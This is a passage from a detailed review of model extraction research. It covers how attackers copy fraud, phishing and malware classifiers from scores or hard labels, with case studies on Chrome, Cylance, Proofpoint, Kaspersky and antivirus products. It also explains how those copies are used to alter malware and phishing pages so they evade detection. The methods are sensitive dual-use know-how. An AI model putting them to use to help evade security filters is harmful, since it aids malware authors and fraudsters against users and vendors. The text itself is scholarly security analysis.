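Without scores, the thief in the invented example can't solve for the weights with three payments, but can still search for the boundary. They keep the amount at the shop's average and try distances between 0 and 10,000 km, halving the range each time. After ten payments, they know to within 10 km where the model switches from accept to decline. Ten more payments, made from home with amounts up to $1,000 above average, locate the switch for amount to within a dollar. Two points fix a straight line, so the thief learns almost the same boundary from 20 hard labels as from three scores. They still can't recover the scores, because weights of 10 and 20 with an intercept of −30 would give the same line.

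For models with many features, Tramèr and colleagues tried retraining, in which the attacker trains a surrogate on the target's labels. The best version started with random inputs, then repeatedly queried the target on new inputs about which the surrogate was least certain and retrained the surrogate. For two-class logistic regression, an average of 827 queries gave more than 99% agreement with the target, about twenty times as many queries as equation solving needed. Neural networks took an average of 108,200 queries to reach 99.16%, and choosing the inputs carefully hardly helped. The researchers didn't try to copy decision trees from labels alone, and expected retraining to do poorly on them.

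Researchers in active learning were already studying how to pick the most informative examples to label, usually to save money on human labellers. Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2018) argued in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* that an attacker with a prediction API is in the same position, with the target model as the labeller. The closest match is query synthesis, a form of active learning in which the learner may invent any input. Any query synthesis algorithm that learns a class of models also extracts models of that class, with the same number of queries and the same guarantee.

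Choosing queries can greatly reduce the number a learner needs. To find a single threshold to within one part in a thousand, a learner needs on the order of a thousand randomly chosen labelled examples, but only about ten if it can choose each one to halve the remaining range. Chandrasekaran and colleagues used an existing query-synthesis algorithm to recover a linear model with 64 features almost exactly from 900 hard labels, which cost nine cents at Amazon's prices. If the model had returned confidence scores, 65 queries would have been enough.

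### Surrogates for evasion

An attacker who wants to evade a model may need only a rough copy. Nicolas Papernot and colleagues built such copies in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), by a method known as substitute training. The attacker has the target label a small set of inputs, trains a neural network on them, and uses that surrogate to generate the next queries. For each existing input x, the new one is:

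x′ = x + λ · sign(J_g(x)[f(x)])

Here f(x) is the class that the target gave to x, and g is the surrogate. J_g(x)[f(x)] lists how much the surrogate's output for that class changes with each feature, and λ sets the step size. The new inputs therefore move in directions that change the surrogate's output, which helps the surrogate learn where the target's boundary lies. After several rounds, the attacker designs evasive inputs against the surrogate and sends them to the target.

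With 800 queries per surrogate, this method succeeded 96.19% of the time on a model hosted by Amazon and 88.94% on one hosted by Google. The surrogates didn't have to match their targets very closely. In another experiment, one agreed with its target on only 78% of test inputs after nine rounds, and a variant that periodically changed the step reached 89%.

Each round doubles the number of inputs, so 100 starting examples grow to 51,200 after nine rounds. A follow-up, *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), limited the growth by keeping a random sample of the new inputs. If the set doubles for three rounds and then grows by 400 inputs in each of the next six, the attacker needs 3,200 queries in total.

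Only the surrogate has to be a model whose output changes smoothly. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes that substitute training has therefore worked on decision trees as well as neural networks. Its early targets included a traffic-sign classifier, but an attacker can change the pixels of an image far more freely than the features of a program.

### Accuracy, fidelity and exact recovery

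By the late 2010s, researchers were using "extraction" to describe different achievements. In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) distinguished accuracy, fidelity and functional equivalence as separate goals. A thief who wants to resell the copy cares most about accuracy, while one planning evasion cares most about fidelity, which is measured on a chosen range of inputs. Functional equivalence is the hardest goal and requires the copy to give the same output as the target on every possible input.

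Even a functionally equivalent copy doesn't reveal a neural network's original weights. Doubling all the weights going into one unit and halving those coming out leaves a standard network's output unchanged, so an attacker can't distinguish the two versions by querying them. An attacker also can't be sure of reaching equivalence in general, because the network may behave differently in a tiny region of its input space that the attacker never queries.

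Accuracy is the easiest of the three goals. Jagielski and colleagues copied a model that read house numbers in photographs. Ordinary training on 250 labelled queries gave a copy that was 79% accurate. A method that also learned from unlabelled photographs reached 96%, close to the target's 97%, but those photographs were the target's own training images.

*Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2023) objects to results like this one in general, arguing that much of the reported success of extraction comes from data the attackers already hold and that researchers should test attackers who have little or none. One of its examples is the neural network that Tramèr and colleagues copied with about a thousand queries, a result that active-learning experiments don't match. That comparison is a little unfair, since each of those queries returned five probabilities rather than one label. The objection is stronger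 against surrogates trained on realistic data. A malware author can download large public collections of programs, but an ordinary card thief has no comparable collection of a bank's payment records.

Fidelity is harder, partly because training a neural network involves chance. Jagielski and colleagues repeatedly trained copies of a clothing-image classifier, assuming the attacker knew the target's exact training setup. Agreement on ordinary test images never exceeded 93.7%, even when they fixed every source of randomness except small variations in the graphics processor's arithmetic. Agreement was between 65% and 74% on images altered to fool the target. These lower figures matter more to someone planning evasion, who works with altered inputs. The researchers' best copy of the house-number model reached 97.6%, so 93.7% is not a universal ceiling.

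To get past this limit, the researchers calculated the weights directly. They attacked networks with one hidden layer, whose units output zero until their input crosses a threshold and then increase linearly. As the attacker moves the network's input along a straight line, the output forms straight segments with a kink wherever a unit switches on or off. The change in slope at each kink gives that unit's weights, up to a common factor. Once the attacker has the first layer, they can find the second by solving a set of linear equations.

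Copying a network with 12,500 parameters took about 150,000 queries, and the copy agreed with the original on all 10,000 test images. With 100,000 parameters and about 1.2 million queries, the copy and the original disagreed on two images. The attack needs the network's raw outputs at very high precision and fails if the API returns only labels. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020) extended the approach to deeper networks, recovering them layer by layer and far more precisely. It also replaced perfect equivalence with a measurable standard, which requires the outputs of the copy and the original to differ by no more than ε on at least a fraction 1 − δ of inputs.

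### Tree ensembles and hidden features

These exact methods apply to few fraud or malware classifiers. Many are tree ensembles, which combine the outputs of dozens or hundreds of decision trees. An ensemble's score changes in steps, so an attacker has no smooth equation to solve or change of slope to measure.

Path finding also fails, because the score no longer identifies a leaf. Suppose one tree adds 0.1 or 0.3 to the score and another adds 0.2 or 0.4. A total of 0.5 could be 0.1 plus 0.4 or 0.3 plus 0.2, and the attacker can't tell which. With hundreds of trees, a single change to the input may also move it to a new leaf in several trees at once. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that ensembles would yield only coarse copies, but didn't test any. Chandrasekaran and colleagues described a way to make an approximate copy of a random forest, a common type of ensemble, from labels alone. Their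 method selects queries from a pool of examples the attacker already has.

Hidden features cause more trouble than ensembles, because equation solving requires the attacker to know the value of every feature in every query. Suppose the invented fraud model has a third feature, the card's recent history, and the history of the card used for the second payment adds 0.5 to the log-odds. The score is then 0.18 instead of 0.12. The thief, who doesn't know about the third feature, calculates a weight of 1.5 for the amount instead of 1, and concludes that the limit for a buyer at home is $200 above average instead of $300. Repeating the payment on the same card may not correct the mistake, because the earlier attempts are now part of the card's history.

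A malware author can compute known features exactly but can't set them independently. Recovering a logistic regression on Ember's 2,381 features would take only 2,382 suitable queries, but each query must be a real file, and adding one string to a file changes its size, its byte statistics and probably several other measurements. If the vendor keeps its features secret, the author doesn't know which measurements to put in the equations. Amazon's bins were easier to work out because the researchers knew the original inputs and could vary them one at a time. Jagielski and colleagues thought unknown features were probably not a serious obstacle, but they based this only on preliminary work and left the question for later.

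Surrogate models avoid some of these problems, since an attacker can train one on different features from the target's and judge it only by how often its answers match the target's. Researchers later copied antivirus products this way.

### Extraction in recent surveys

Since 2020, extraction has spread beyond the small classifiers of the early experiments. Zhao and colleagues describe attacks on language models, image generators and the object detectors in self-driving cars. Some of these attacks read a device's electromagnetic emissions instead of its answers. They also write that theory can't yet quantify the fundamental limits of extraction. An attacker can calculate how many queries it takes to extract a logistic regression with known features, but has no such formula for a large tree ensemble that uses hidden payment history.

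Surveys have also begun to treat extraction and poisoning together. In *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, Wang and Luan (2026) group attacks by direction, such as from data to model or from model to data, and trace how one attack affects another. For instance, a stolen copy of a model can help an attacker recover training data. But poisoning can hinder extraction. In a 2025 study they cite, planting a backdoor in a model made later attempts to copy it less effective.

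## Copies of commercial security filters, 2016 to 2021

In most of the early extraction experiments, researchers attacked models they had trained themselves. Between 2016 and 2021, three outside teams studied security filters already in public use, and the antivirus company Kaspersky ran a similar test on itself. Two of the filters judged web pages and email instead of payments or files, but they are the closest documented cases to copying a commercial fraud detector.

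Chrome's phishing filter and Cylance's malware model ran on users' own computers, so outsiders could reverse-engineer them by examining the software. Proofpoint's email filter ran on mail servers, and two researchers copied it from its scores, which makes it the clearest case of extraction by query. Kaspersky trained a proxy model on files that were not used to train the original.

### The phishing filter inside Chrome

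Google's Chrome browser compares the address of every page with lists of known dangerous sites. To catch phishing pages too new for the lists, it also runs a classifier on the user's computer. Liang, Su and colleagues, in *Cracking Classifiers for Evasion* (2016), took that classifier apart. It turned out to be a logistic regression built from 2,130 rules, which together give the log-odds L of a page's score:

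L = Σ W_i · V_i1 · … · V_in, summed over i = 1, …, 2130

W_i is the weight of rule i, and V_i1 to V_in are the values of the rule's features, such as a phrase in the text or a part of the web address. One rule has no features, and the others have one to four each. Feature values lie between 0 and 1, and a missing feature counts as 0, so a rule affects the score only if the page has all its features. If the score is 0.5 or more, Chrome sends the address to Google, whose servers make the final decision. A page that scores less opens normally, without a closer check by Google's servers.

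Liang and colleagues ran Chromium, the open-source version of Chrome, in a debugging tool and read the weights from the computer's memory. The features were harder to get because Google had stored only their hashes. A hash is a fixed-length code that is impractical to turn back into the original text, but anyone can hash a guess and see whether the codes match. Most of the features were ordinary words, short phrases or pieces of web addresses, so the researchers could guess them by using public data and trying combinations of letters. They recovered 815 of the 1,009 features with about a day of computing, which gave them 1,807 complete rules (84.8%) and parts of another 196.

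They tested this knowledge on 100 recent phishing pages. Adding features that counted in a page's favour got all 100 past the latest version of Chrome, and so did removing features that counted against it. No page needed more than five removals. Adding six terms to one imitation of a bank's login page reduced its score from 0.9986 to 0.2784. Its log-odds fell by about 7.5, an average of 1.25 per term.

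All the analysis took place on the researchers' own machines, so Google could not have noticed it. Retraining would not have helped much, because Chrome regularly downloaded updated models and an attacker could have read each new one in the same way. Liang and colleagues considered longer phrases, closed source code and deliberately confusing code as defences, and concluded that these would only slow an attacker down.

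Their paper records no response from Google. By 2023 Google had added a second classifier, a neural network that examines a small screenshot of the page. In *A Good Fishman Knows All the Angles*, Miao, Feng and colleagues, including several of the original researchers, found that the 2016 technique still worked on the older classifier. They also extracted the new network from computer memory. They then altered 135 phishing pages so that the network missed all of them, though the pages still looked much the same to a person. After the researchers retrained the network on 50 of the altered pages, it detected the other 85. However, the same method had produced both groups of pages, and an attacker who extracted the retrained network could design new alterations against it.

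### Cylance's malware model

Cylance, an antivirus company owned by BlackBerry, also shipped its model to customers, in encrypted form. *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) describes how Skylight Cyber, an Australian security firm, studied it. With detailed logging switched on, the product recorded a score for each file, from −1000 for the most malicious to +1000 for the most harmless. Skylight worked out how the software read the model, and could then run the scoring component separately and observe how it scored files.

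The component turned each program into 7,000 features. A small neural network converted these to 256 values, then to another 256, and finally to a single score. Another mechanism could override that score if a program closely resembled one of a few dozen known families. Skylight guessed that Cylance had added this list of exceptions to correct mistakes in the main model.

An attacker would have had to match thousands of features to imitate a program on the list. Skylight instead looked for features with too much influence, and found that many of them depended only on the text strings inside a file. Strings typical of one trusted program raised the score so much that they could outweigh all the other features. Skylight confirmed this by scoring files with the original model on its own machine, so it didn't need to train a surrogate.

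This weakness let Skylight disguise all ten of the most common malware programs of May 2019 and nearly 90% of a larger set of 384. The score of one well-known hacking tool rose from −852 to 999. CERT/CC's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a note from a US centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, gives the success rate as about 85% according to Skylight and 50% according to Cylance. CERT/CC considered the difference unimportant, because even at 50% an attacker could easily find a file that passed.

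Skylight published its findings on 18 July 2019 without telling Cylance first, according to *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'* (Loeb, 2019). Three days later, BlackBerry (2019) denied that the bypass was universal and said it defeated only one of the product's anti-malware components, in certain circumstances. The company had added checks for tampering, changed the model so it could detect when some features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. It had already updated its cloud scoring and promised new software for customers' computers within days.

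CERT/CC expected the patch to stop the strings Skylight had used, but thought the remaining features "almost certainly provide adequate freedom for tampering". It based this view on neural networks in other fields, such as face recognition, and said it knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of program files made tampering harder.

BlackBerry then asked SE Labs, an independent testing company, to try the same technique and some others on the repaired business product. In September, BlackBerry's *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (2019) reported that the product's machine-learning features had caught every altered file, but it did not give the number of files. The next day, Skylight said that its method still worked on the home edition. Both statements can be true, because they concern different products. But BlackBerry had told CERT/CC at the end of July that it had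 "fully remediated" the flaw, which was apparently wrong for home users.

### The scores in Proofpoint's email headers

Will Pearce and Nick Landers had no copy of the email filter Proofpoint Email Protection to examine, but they noticed that it wrote its model's scores into the headers of the messages it processed. Headers are the lines of technical information that travel with an email and that most readers never see. The two worked at the security company Silent Break Security, according to PromptRiskDB's *ProofPoint Evasion*, which reproduces MITRE's record of the case and marks it as an exercise, meaning that researchers, not criminals, carried it out.

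Pearce and Landers sent many emails through Proofpoint's filter, collected the scores and trained a model to predict them. They call the result a "copy-cat model" in *Proofpoint Functional Extraction* (2019), the page for the code they presented at the DerbyCon security conference. They used the model to learn what improved an email's score, then wrote malicious emails that received better scores from the live filter.

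Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) explains that customers used the header mainly to see scoring results in other software further along the mail system. An administrator might use it to see why a message had gone to the spam folder. Someone copying the model could use the same score as a training label. Pearce and Landers got a score for each message, which gave them more information than Lowd and Meek's spammer, who learned only whether a message had arrived.

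The scores were useful for training a copy of the filter, and an outsider could sometimes read them without an account. If a message was addressed to someone who didn't exist, a customer's mail server might return it to the sender with the header still attached. Proofpoint advised customers to turn on a feature that rejects such messages earlier. It also said they could remove the header without making the product less effective.

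On 30 March 2020, MITRE published CVE-2019-20634, a flaw that let outsiders build a copy of a model from its scores. A CVE number identifies a publicly known flaw in a particular product, and vendors are used to responding with advisories and fixes. CERT/CC's note on Skylight's more damaging work on Cylance listed no CVE number.

The official rating was 3.7 out of 10, or "low". The standard formula behind it considers loss of confidentiality, damage to the integrity of data, and loss of availability separately. MITRE's record lists a low impact on confidentiality, none on the other two, and a highly complex attack. The rating therefore covers the leaked scores but does not account for any malicious email that the copy might help to deliver. INCIBE's *CVE-2019-20634* (2020), an entry from Spain's cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw 4.3, or "medium", on an older version of the scale. NIST,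 which keeps the US vulnerability database, filed it under "incorrect comparison", a general category of programming error that is a poor fit for a model leaking its scores.

Proofpoint did not dispute that the researchers had modelled its score, but it argued that the copy was of limited use. The score came from an intermediate stage of a spam engine called MLX, and the product did not use it directly to block spam. MLX did not detect viruses, and most customers also ran a newer engine that adjusted its scoring for each recipient in real time. Proofpoint also updated its spam rules every five minutes, but these updates would make a copy outdated only if they changed the score it imitated.

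These are reasonable arguments for a low rating, and the published evidence is not enough to determine how much the copy helped. MITRE's CVE record and AVID's *ProofPoint Evasion* (2023) omit the agreement rate between the copy and the original, the number of queries, and the number of emails that got through. According to AVID's entry, the live system did not detect the researchers' emails. That shows the method worked at least some of the time, but not how well it would have worked against a customer running both engines.

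### Kaspersky's proxy for its own model

Many antivirus vendors keep their models in the cloud and don't return scores. In 2021, Kaspersky tested how well an attacker could do under those conditions. Its researchers assumed that the attacker knows the features, because the product extracts them on the user's computer, and can get a hard label for any file by scanning it.

MITRE describes the target as a production antimalware product whose feature extractor the researchers reverse-engineered. Kaspersky describes it as a network "similar to our product model" and says only that an outsider could recover the feature extraction by reverse engineering, which its own staff presumably did not need to do.

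The researchers trained the target model on about 300 million files, half of them malicious. With its threshold set to allow one false positive per 100,000 harmless files, the model caught about 60% of the malware in a test collection. When they had full access to the model, the researchers could make it miss about 89% of the malicious files they tried. They used this rate as the baseline for judging an attacker without such access.

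To simulate that attacker, they collected malicious and harmless files that were not in the target's training set. They labelled the files twice, once with the verdicts of the full antivirus product and once with those of the target alone. They then trained several proxy networks, whose layers differed in number and size from the target's, and altered malware to evade the proxies. This is substitute training, except that the attacker labels existing files instead of generating new queries. The altered samples evaded the target about as often as those designed with full access to it, and sometimes more often, though they took more steps to produce.

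A proxy trained on the target's verdicts is a surrogate for the target, while one trained on the whole product's verdicts is a surrogate for a larger system that catches malware the target misses. Kaspersky didn't report how often either kind agreed with the target, so the results show only how useful the proxies were for evasion. The attacker also started with the big advantages of a large collection of files and exact knowledge of the features.

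The success rates may also be somewhat high because the researchers worked partly on the list of measurements instead of on finished programs. A real text string changes several entries in that list at once, but they changed one at a time to keep the experiment simple. They said this made almost no difference.

Kaspersky's researchers found a less general weakness than Cylance's. They averaged their successful alterations into a single addition that might work on any file, but it defeated detection for only 17% of the malware. Using several averages, each for a group of similar alterations, raised the figure to 25–30%. An attacker would have had to tailor most of the changes to the individual file, which is much easier to automate with a proxy than without one.

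The company also tried several defences. Training a new model on the scores of the old one did not help, and neither did adding random noise to the training data. A third method scored each file several times with parts of the network randomly switched off, because the scores of altered files tended to vary more. It could catch half of the altered files, but at that setting it also wrongly marked about 10% of unaltered malware as altered. The researchers suggested a network in which added content can only make a file look more suspicious, which would rule out this kind of attack. They gave no test results for it.

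Kaspersky's main answer was that its products don't rely on one model. They also use detection rules, observe how programs behave and send difficult cases to human analysts, so fooling the network alone would not get malware past the product. That is plausible, and BlackBerry had said something similar about Cylance, but Kaspersky's account gives results only for attacks on the network, not on the complete product.

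## Copying malware detectors from yes-or-no verdicts, 2018 to 2026

Kaspersky's researchers knew exactly which features their malware model used when they trained a proxy for it, but outsiders have less information. Since 2018, several academic teams have copied malware detectors using only their yes-or-no verdicts, at first from research models and later from commercial antivirus products. The best copies agree with their targets on 99% of test files. This figure can overstate how much the copying achieved, because any good malware detector agrees with an antivirus product most of the time, even if it wasn't trained on the product's verdicts.

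### Why malware detectors are hard to copy

An antivirus verdict of yes or no gives an attacker less information than the scores Tramèr and colleagues collected, each of which gave them an equation. In *Query-Efficient Black-Box Attack Against Sequence-Based Malware Classifiers*, Rosenberg, Elovici and colleagues (2018) measured how much scores help an attacker who queries the target directly while altering malware, without building a copy. With the same number of queries, the attack succeeded about 98% of the time when the target returned scores and 88% when it returned only labels.

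Recovering a network's actual weights from hard labels is harder still, and people who copy malware detectors train surrogates instead. In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) carried out the full recovery, but only for networks with 16 units per layer that classified small images of digits or clothes.

Attackers usually have to copy a malware detector without knowing which features it uses. A product may unpack a file or run it in an emulator before classifying it. The verdict may then come from a learned model, a hand-written rule or a signature (a stored pattern that identifies known malware).

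New inputs are also hard to make. In *Offensive Applications of Machine Learning in Cybersecurity*, Rigaki (2025) points out that generating new working malware is far more complicated than rotating a picture. Frequent updates and the risk of being noticed also limit how long an attacker can keep submitting files.

A useful copy must also flag very few harmless files. If an attacker has 4,000 labelled files, of which 700 are harmless, a 1% false positive rate is seven files, which is too few to set the copy's threshold precisely.

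### Synthetic behaviour and pictures of files

Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues made an early attempt in *Generic Black-Box End-to-End Attack* (2017, presented at a conference in 2018). They adapted substitute training, a method Papernot and colleagues had used on image classifiers, to attack detectors that record a running program's API calls, the requests it makes to the operating system, such as opening a file. The attacker knew which calls the detector recorded, but not what type of model it was.

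The researchers started with 70 real recordings and generated synthetic variations until they had 2,240, all of which the target labelled. They then used the surrogate to choose harmless extra calls for malware to make. The altered malware got past ten kinds of neural network and a random forest at least 93% of the time, compared with only about 70% for a support vector machine, a logistic regression and a set of boosted trees.

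The researchers attacked only their own classifiers because they could find no commercial product of this type to test. A real product would also have been harder to query. The classifiers represented each API call as a row of zeros with a single 1, and the method as described shifts these numbers by 0.2. The shifted numbers don't correspond to calls a program can make, so an attacker who could submit only programs would have needed another way to produce training data.

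Ali and Eshete (2020), in *Best-Effort Adversarial Approximation of Black-Box Malware Classifiers*, dropped the assumption that the attacker knows the target's features. They turned each file into an image coloured according to its bytes, then retrained the last layer of a public image classifier using labels from the target, a neural network that read raw bytes. After 16,000 queries, the best copy agreed with the target on 89% of test files.

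That result is weaker than it sounds, because 83% of the test files were malware. If the target correctly classified 93% of the malicious files and 93% of the benign ones, a copy that labeled every file malicious would have agreed with it about 78% of the time. Ali and Eshete also copied the public Ember model, with up to 97% agreement after 150,000 queries. But Ember supplied only features, so they couldn't convert the files to images, and these copies used the same features as the target.

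### Choosing which files to send

Rigaki and Garcia conducted the most thorough study of this kind, comparing ways of choosing queries and ways of building the surrogate. Their attacker is a malware author who has a collection of files and sees only the target's hard labels. The attacker uses active learning, retraining the surrogate after each round of queries and using it to choose which files to submit next.

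They tested four ways of choosing:

- Random sampling ignores the surrogate.
- Entropy sampling picks the files about which the surrogate is least certain. If it gives a file probability p of being malicious, the uncertainty is H(p) = −p·log₂(p) − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p). This is 1 for a probability of 0.5, but only 0.08 for a probability of 0.99.
- Entropy with k-medoids takes the 10,000 most uncertain files, sorts them into groups and sends the file at the centre of each group. This avoids spending queries on near-duplicates.
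- Monte Carlo dropout scores each file 20 times with random parts of the network switched off, averages the results and then picks the most uncertain files.

With 25,000 queries to the Ember model, a tree-ensemble surrogate reached 90.8% agreement with it when the queried files were chosen at random and 97.3% when they were chosen for uncertainty. More elaborate selection methods were only sometimes better than plain entropy sampling, and only slightly.

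Ordinary neural networks made poor surrogates at low false positive rates, so Rigaki and Garcia designed two alternatives. The first, dualFFNN, takes the file's true label as an extra input, so it only has to learn where the target's verdicts differ from the true labels. This is reasonable because attackers often know whether their own files are malicious, but the resulting copy can't classify a file whose true label is unknown.

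The other design, FFNN-TL, adds a public dataset whose labels didn't come from the target. Training minimises a weighted error:

L = 0.8 · (average error on files labelled by the target) + 0.2 · (average error on public files)

The network learns to recognise malware in general from the public data, and the heavier weight on the target's verdicts makes it match that target more closely. The public dataset can consist of features alone, so Ember can be used even though it contains no files that a product could scan.

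### Three public models and four products

Rigaki and Garcia copied three public models whose features they knew: the Ember tree ensemble, and a tree ensemble and a neural network from Sorel20m. The best copies were all dualFFNN networks, which reached peak agreement with their targets after about 13,000 queries. The targets had trained on 600,000 to 20 million files. Agreement also depended on the attacker's data, and it peaked at about 96% when the researchers used Ember files to copy the Sorel20m models.

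They then attacked four leading antivirus products for home users, labeled AV1 to AV4. Each product answered 4,000 queries while running offline in a virtual machine, so that updates couldn't change it during the experiment. The best copies were FFNN-TL networks, whose agreement with the products ranged from 96.9% to 99.0%. Without the public data, the plain neural network never got above 83%. The antivirus company Avast partly funded the work.

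The target's accuracy is a useful baseline for interpreting these numbers. A detector that is always right would agree with the target exactly when the target is right, so its agreement would equal the target's accuracy without any queries.

| Target | Agreement of the best copy | Agreement of a detector that is always right |
|---|---|---|
| Ember 2018 | 97.8% | 96.5% |
| Sorel20m tree ensemble | 99.1% | 98.9% |
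| Sorel20m neural network | 98.9% | 98.7% |
| AV1 | 97.4% | 98.2% |
| AV2 | 99.0% | 99.9% |
| AV3 | 98.6% | 99.5% |
| AV4 | 96.9% | 96.9% |

None of the copied products beats this imaginary detector by a meaningful margin. The copy of AV1 was more accurate than AV1 (99.1% against 98.2%), which makes it a good malware detector but a poor guide to what AV1 misses.

The published figures also suggest that AV1's copy reproduced only about a dozen of AV1's 770 or so mistakes on the 42,612 test files. AV1 was wrong on 1.80% of the files and the copy on 0.89%, so they would have disagreed on 2.69% if they had never been wrong about the same file. They disagreed on 2.63%. Each shared mistake removes two disagreements, so both were wrong on about 0.03% of files. By the same calculation, AV4's copy reproduced about a third of AV4's mistakes.

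The Ember model was much easier to copy. DualFFNN's result on it is hard to judge, because DualFFNN could have scored 96.5% by repeating the true label it was given. The tree-ensemble surrogate was not given the true label, yet it reproduced nearly three quarters of the Ember model's mistakes. However, it used the same features as the Ember model and was the same type of model, and an attacker copying a commercial product can't count on either advantage.

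### Evasion built on the copies

Rigaki and Garcia next used their surrogates with two existing tools to alter malware automatically, changing how it looks to a scanner while keeping it working. Between 35% and 70% of the files altered using the dualFFNN surrogate evaded detection when tested against the Ember model or the Sorel20m tree ensemble.

With the more successful tool, the detection rate fell from 89% to about 56% for AV1 and from 77% to about 48% for AV3. AV2 still caught about 98% of the altered files, and AV4's rate fell only from 82.5% to about 77%. When the researchers connected the products to the internet, AV3 caught 82–83% of the altered files and AV4 caught nearly all of them, but AV1 barely improved.

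Testing altered malware against the product itself worked better than testing it against a copy, but it was very slow. The researchers stopped one such attack on AV4 after 24 hours, before it had finished. A copy can test thousands of files quickly.

However, a faithful copy was hardly more useful for evading the products than a poor one. The plain neural network agreed with AV1 on only 79% of files, yet malware altered using it lowered AV1's detection rate to 57.5%, almost the same as with the 97% copy. The three public models, which were built without querying the products, also did about as well as the surrogates. Rigaki and Garcia make the fair point that the public models will become outdated while an attacker can keep making new surrogates, but in their experiment the 4,000 queries added little evasion.

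An earlier paper, *MAB-Malware* (2020), found that files that evaded one machine-learning research model evaded another more than 80% of the time, but fewer than 7% carried over between such models and commercial antivirus.

In *The Power of MEME* (2023), Rigaki and Garcia combined copying and evasion. A program learns which alterations help malware evade the target, and its attempts are also used to train a surrogate copy of the target. The program then trains against the surrogate, attacks the target again, and adds the new verdicts to the surrogate's training data. With 2,048 training queries per target, this produced surrogates that agreed with their targets 97–99% of the time. Between 32% and 73% of the altered malware evaded the targets, the same three public models and the antivirus program built into Windows.

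The Sorel20m neural network was again difficult to evade, although its surrogate agreed with it on more than 98% of labels. Rigaki and Garcia also measured feature agreement, which reflects whether two models rely on the same features of a file, and found that it was much lower for this target. This may explain the difficulty, because a surrogate can produce the same labels as its target while relying on different features. Altering a file to evade the surrogate may then leave intact the features that lead the target to flag it.

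An attacker who only wants to evade a detector may not need to copy it. In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) trained surrogates on separate data, without the target's answers, and used them to learn a general strategy for altering Android malware. Against other detectors, the strategy succeeded 82% more often than already altered samples that had evaded the same surrogate. The attack still queried the target while altering each file, and all seven targets were research detectors.

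### Finding the bytes behind a verdict

In *Breaking the Black Box*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) set out to copy detectors' verdicts with AVHunter, a system that also locates the parts of a file that a verdict depends on. They tested it on the open-source scanner ClamAV and ten commercial products, including Windows Defender, Kaspersky, ESET, Avast and McAfee.

AVHunter starts with a file that a product flags, masks part of it and scans it again. If the product now passes the file, the masked part contained something that the detection depended on. Repeatedly halving the range narrows this down to a single byte. AVHunter then masks that byte and searches for another, until the product no longer flags the file. The masked files don't have to run, because the scanner only reads them. Only the malware that an attacker finally releases has to work, which avoids one of the usual difficulties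 of copying a malware detector.

For each product, the researchers trained a neural network on about 100,000 malicious and 100,000 harmless files. The network predicts the product's verdict on a new file and the regions of the file that the verdict depends on. On average, the networks' verdicts matched the products' 97.43% of the time. The predicted regions covered 85.07% of the decisive bytes that masking had found and took up 0.05% of the files. About a third of the predicted regions contained no known decisive byte, though some of these regions may have mattered in ways that masking had missed.

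These copies learned the products' mistakes. A detector that was always right would have agreed with the 11 products only 91.46% of the time on average. The clearest case is FProtect, which classified only 66% of the test files correctly. Its copy agreed with it on 97.88% of all the test files, so the copy must have made nearly all the same errors.

Yang and colleagues also trained Rigaki and Garcia's two designs on the same files, and these reached 94.5% and 94.7%. Relative to a detector that is always right, much of the improvement over the earlier study's copies therefore seems to come from far more labelled files and less accurate targets. Knowing the decisive bytes added about three points.

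Rigaki and Garcia tested their copies of the products on newer files than those used for training. The AVHunter test was easier in this respect. The study split its files by malware type instead of by date, so the test files could closely resemble the training files.

The researchers checked whether the copies went out of date, using seven products they could keep updating. Average agreement fell 1.59 points over seven months, from 97.53% to 95.94%. Windows Defender's copy lost the most, 2.29 points, and ESET's lost only 0.21. But the researchers scanned the same test files each time, and a product is unlikely to change its verdict on malware it already recognises. The result therefore doesn't show how well an old copy would predict verdicts on new malware.

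When the researchers used the predicted regions to alter malware, an average of 83.78% of it got past the products, compared with 9.43% and 20.87% for two general methods that didn't use the regions. These figures cover static scanning only, and the researchers acknowledge that a product might still catch the malware when it runs or through cloud analysis. They checked whether the altered programs still worked for only 48 samples, and about 92% did.

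### False alarms in harmless programs

Yang and colleagues also inserted predicted regions into harmless programs, which caused false alarms in 9 of the 11 products. Those nine flagged an average of 81% of the altered programs, with rates from 51% for Ikarus to almost 100% for Avast, AVG and Dr.Web. The researchers found no region that worked on ESET or FProtect, probably because these products require more than one matching region.

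Someone could in principle upload such files to a scanning site and spread false verdicts to other companies, as happened with Kaspersky's planted detections in 2010. This is an inference from the false alarms, because the researchers worked in isolated environments and didn't test whether any company would adopt the verdicts or train on them. A vendor that analysed the files properly could still label them harmless.

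### A learned model or a list of signatures?

AVHunter's surrogate is a learned model, but it seems to copy mostly signatures. In 93.26% of the malware samples, fewer than 20 bytes were decisive. A classifier that adds up thousands of small clues should rarely depend on so few bytes. Masking one byte would barely change its score, so the search for decisive bytes would have to continue through a large part of the file.

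ClamAV's signatures are public, so AVHunter's results can be checked more directly. Yang and colleagues located the matching signature for 96.64% of the samples they examined, and in 97.39% of those cases it overlapped with the bytes AVHunter had found. Nobody outside the companies can repeat this check on the ten commercial products, but the small number of decisive bytes suggests that these products often work similarly to ClamAV.

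The choice of files probably made signatures more prominent. Much of the malware came from public research collections several years old, so vendors have had plenty of time to write signatures for it. A learned model matters most for files nobody has seen before. AVHunter also stops after 20 decisive bytes, which makes it least suited to cases where a learned model most likely made the decision.

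AVHunter is therefore strong evidence that outsiders can copy much of what a static scanner does, but weaker evidence that they can extract the machine-learning part of a commercial product. The difference may not matter much to a malware author, but it would matter more to a vendor deciding what to fix, because replacing exposed signatures is a different job from retraining a model.

### What the queries cost

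Locating decisive bytes takes far more queries than collecting verdicts. Yang and colleagues report an average of 19.20 queries per decisive byte and 66.53 per malware sample, which implies about three and a half decisive bytes per sample. The second average must be for a single product, because spread over all 11 it would allow only about six queries each, too few to locate even one byte by binary search.

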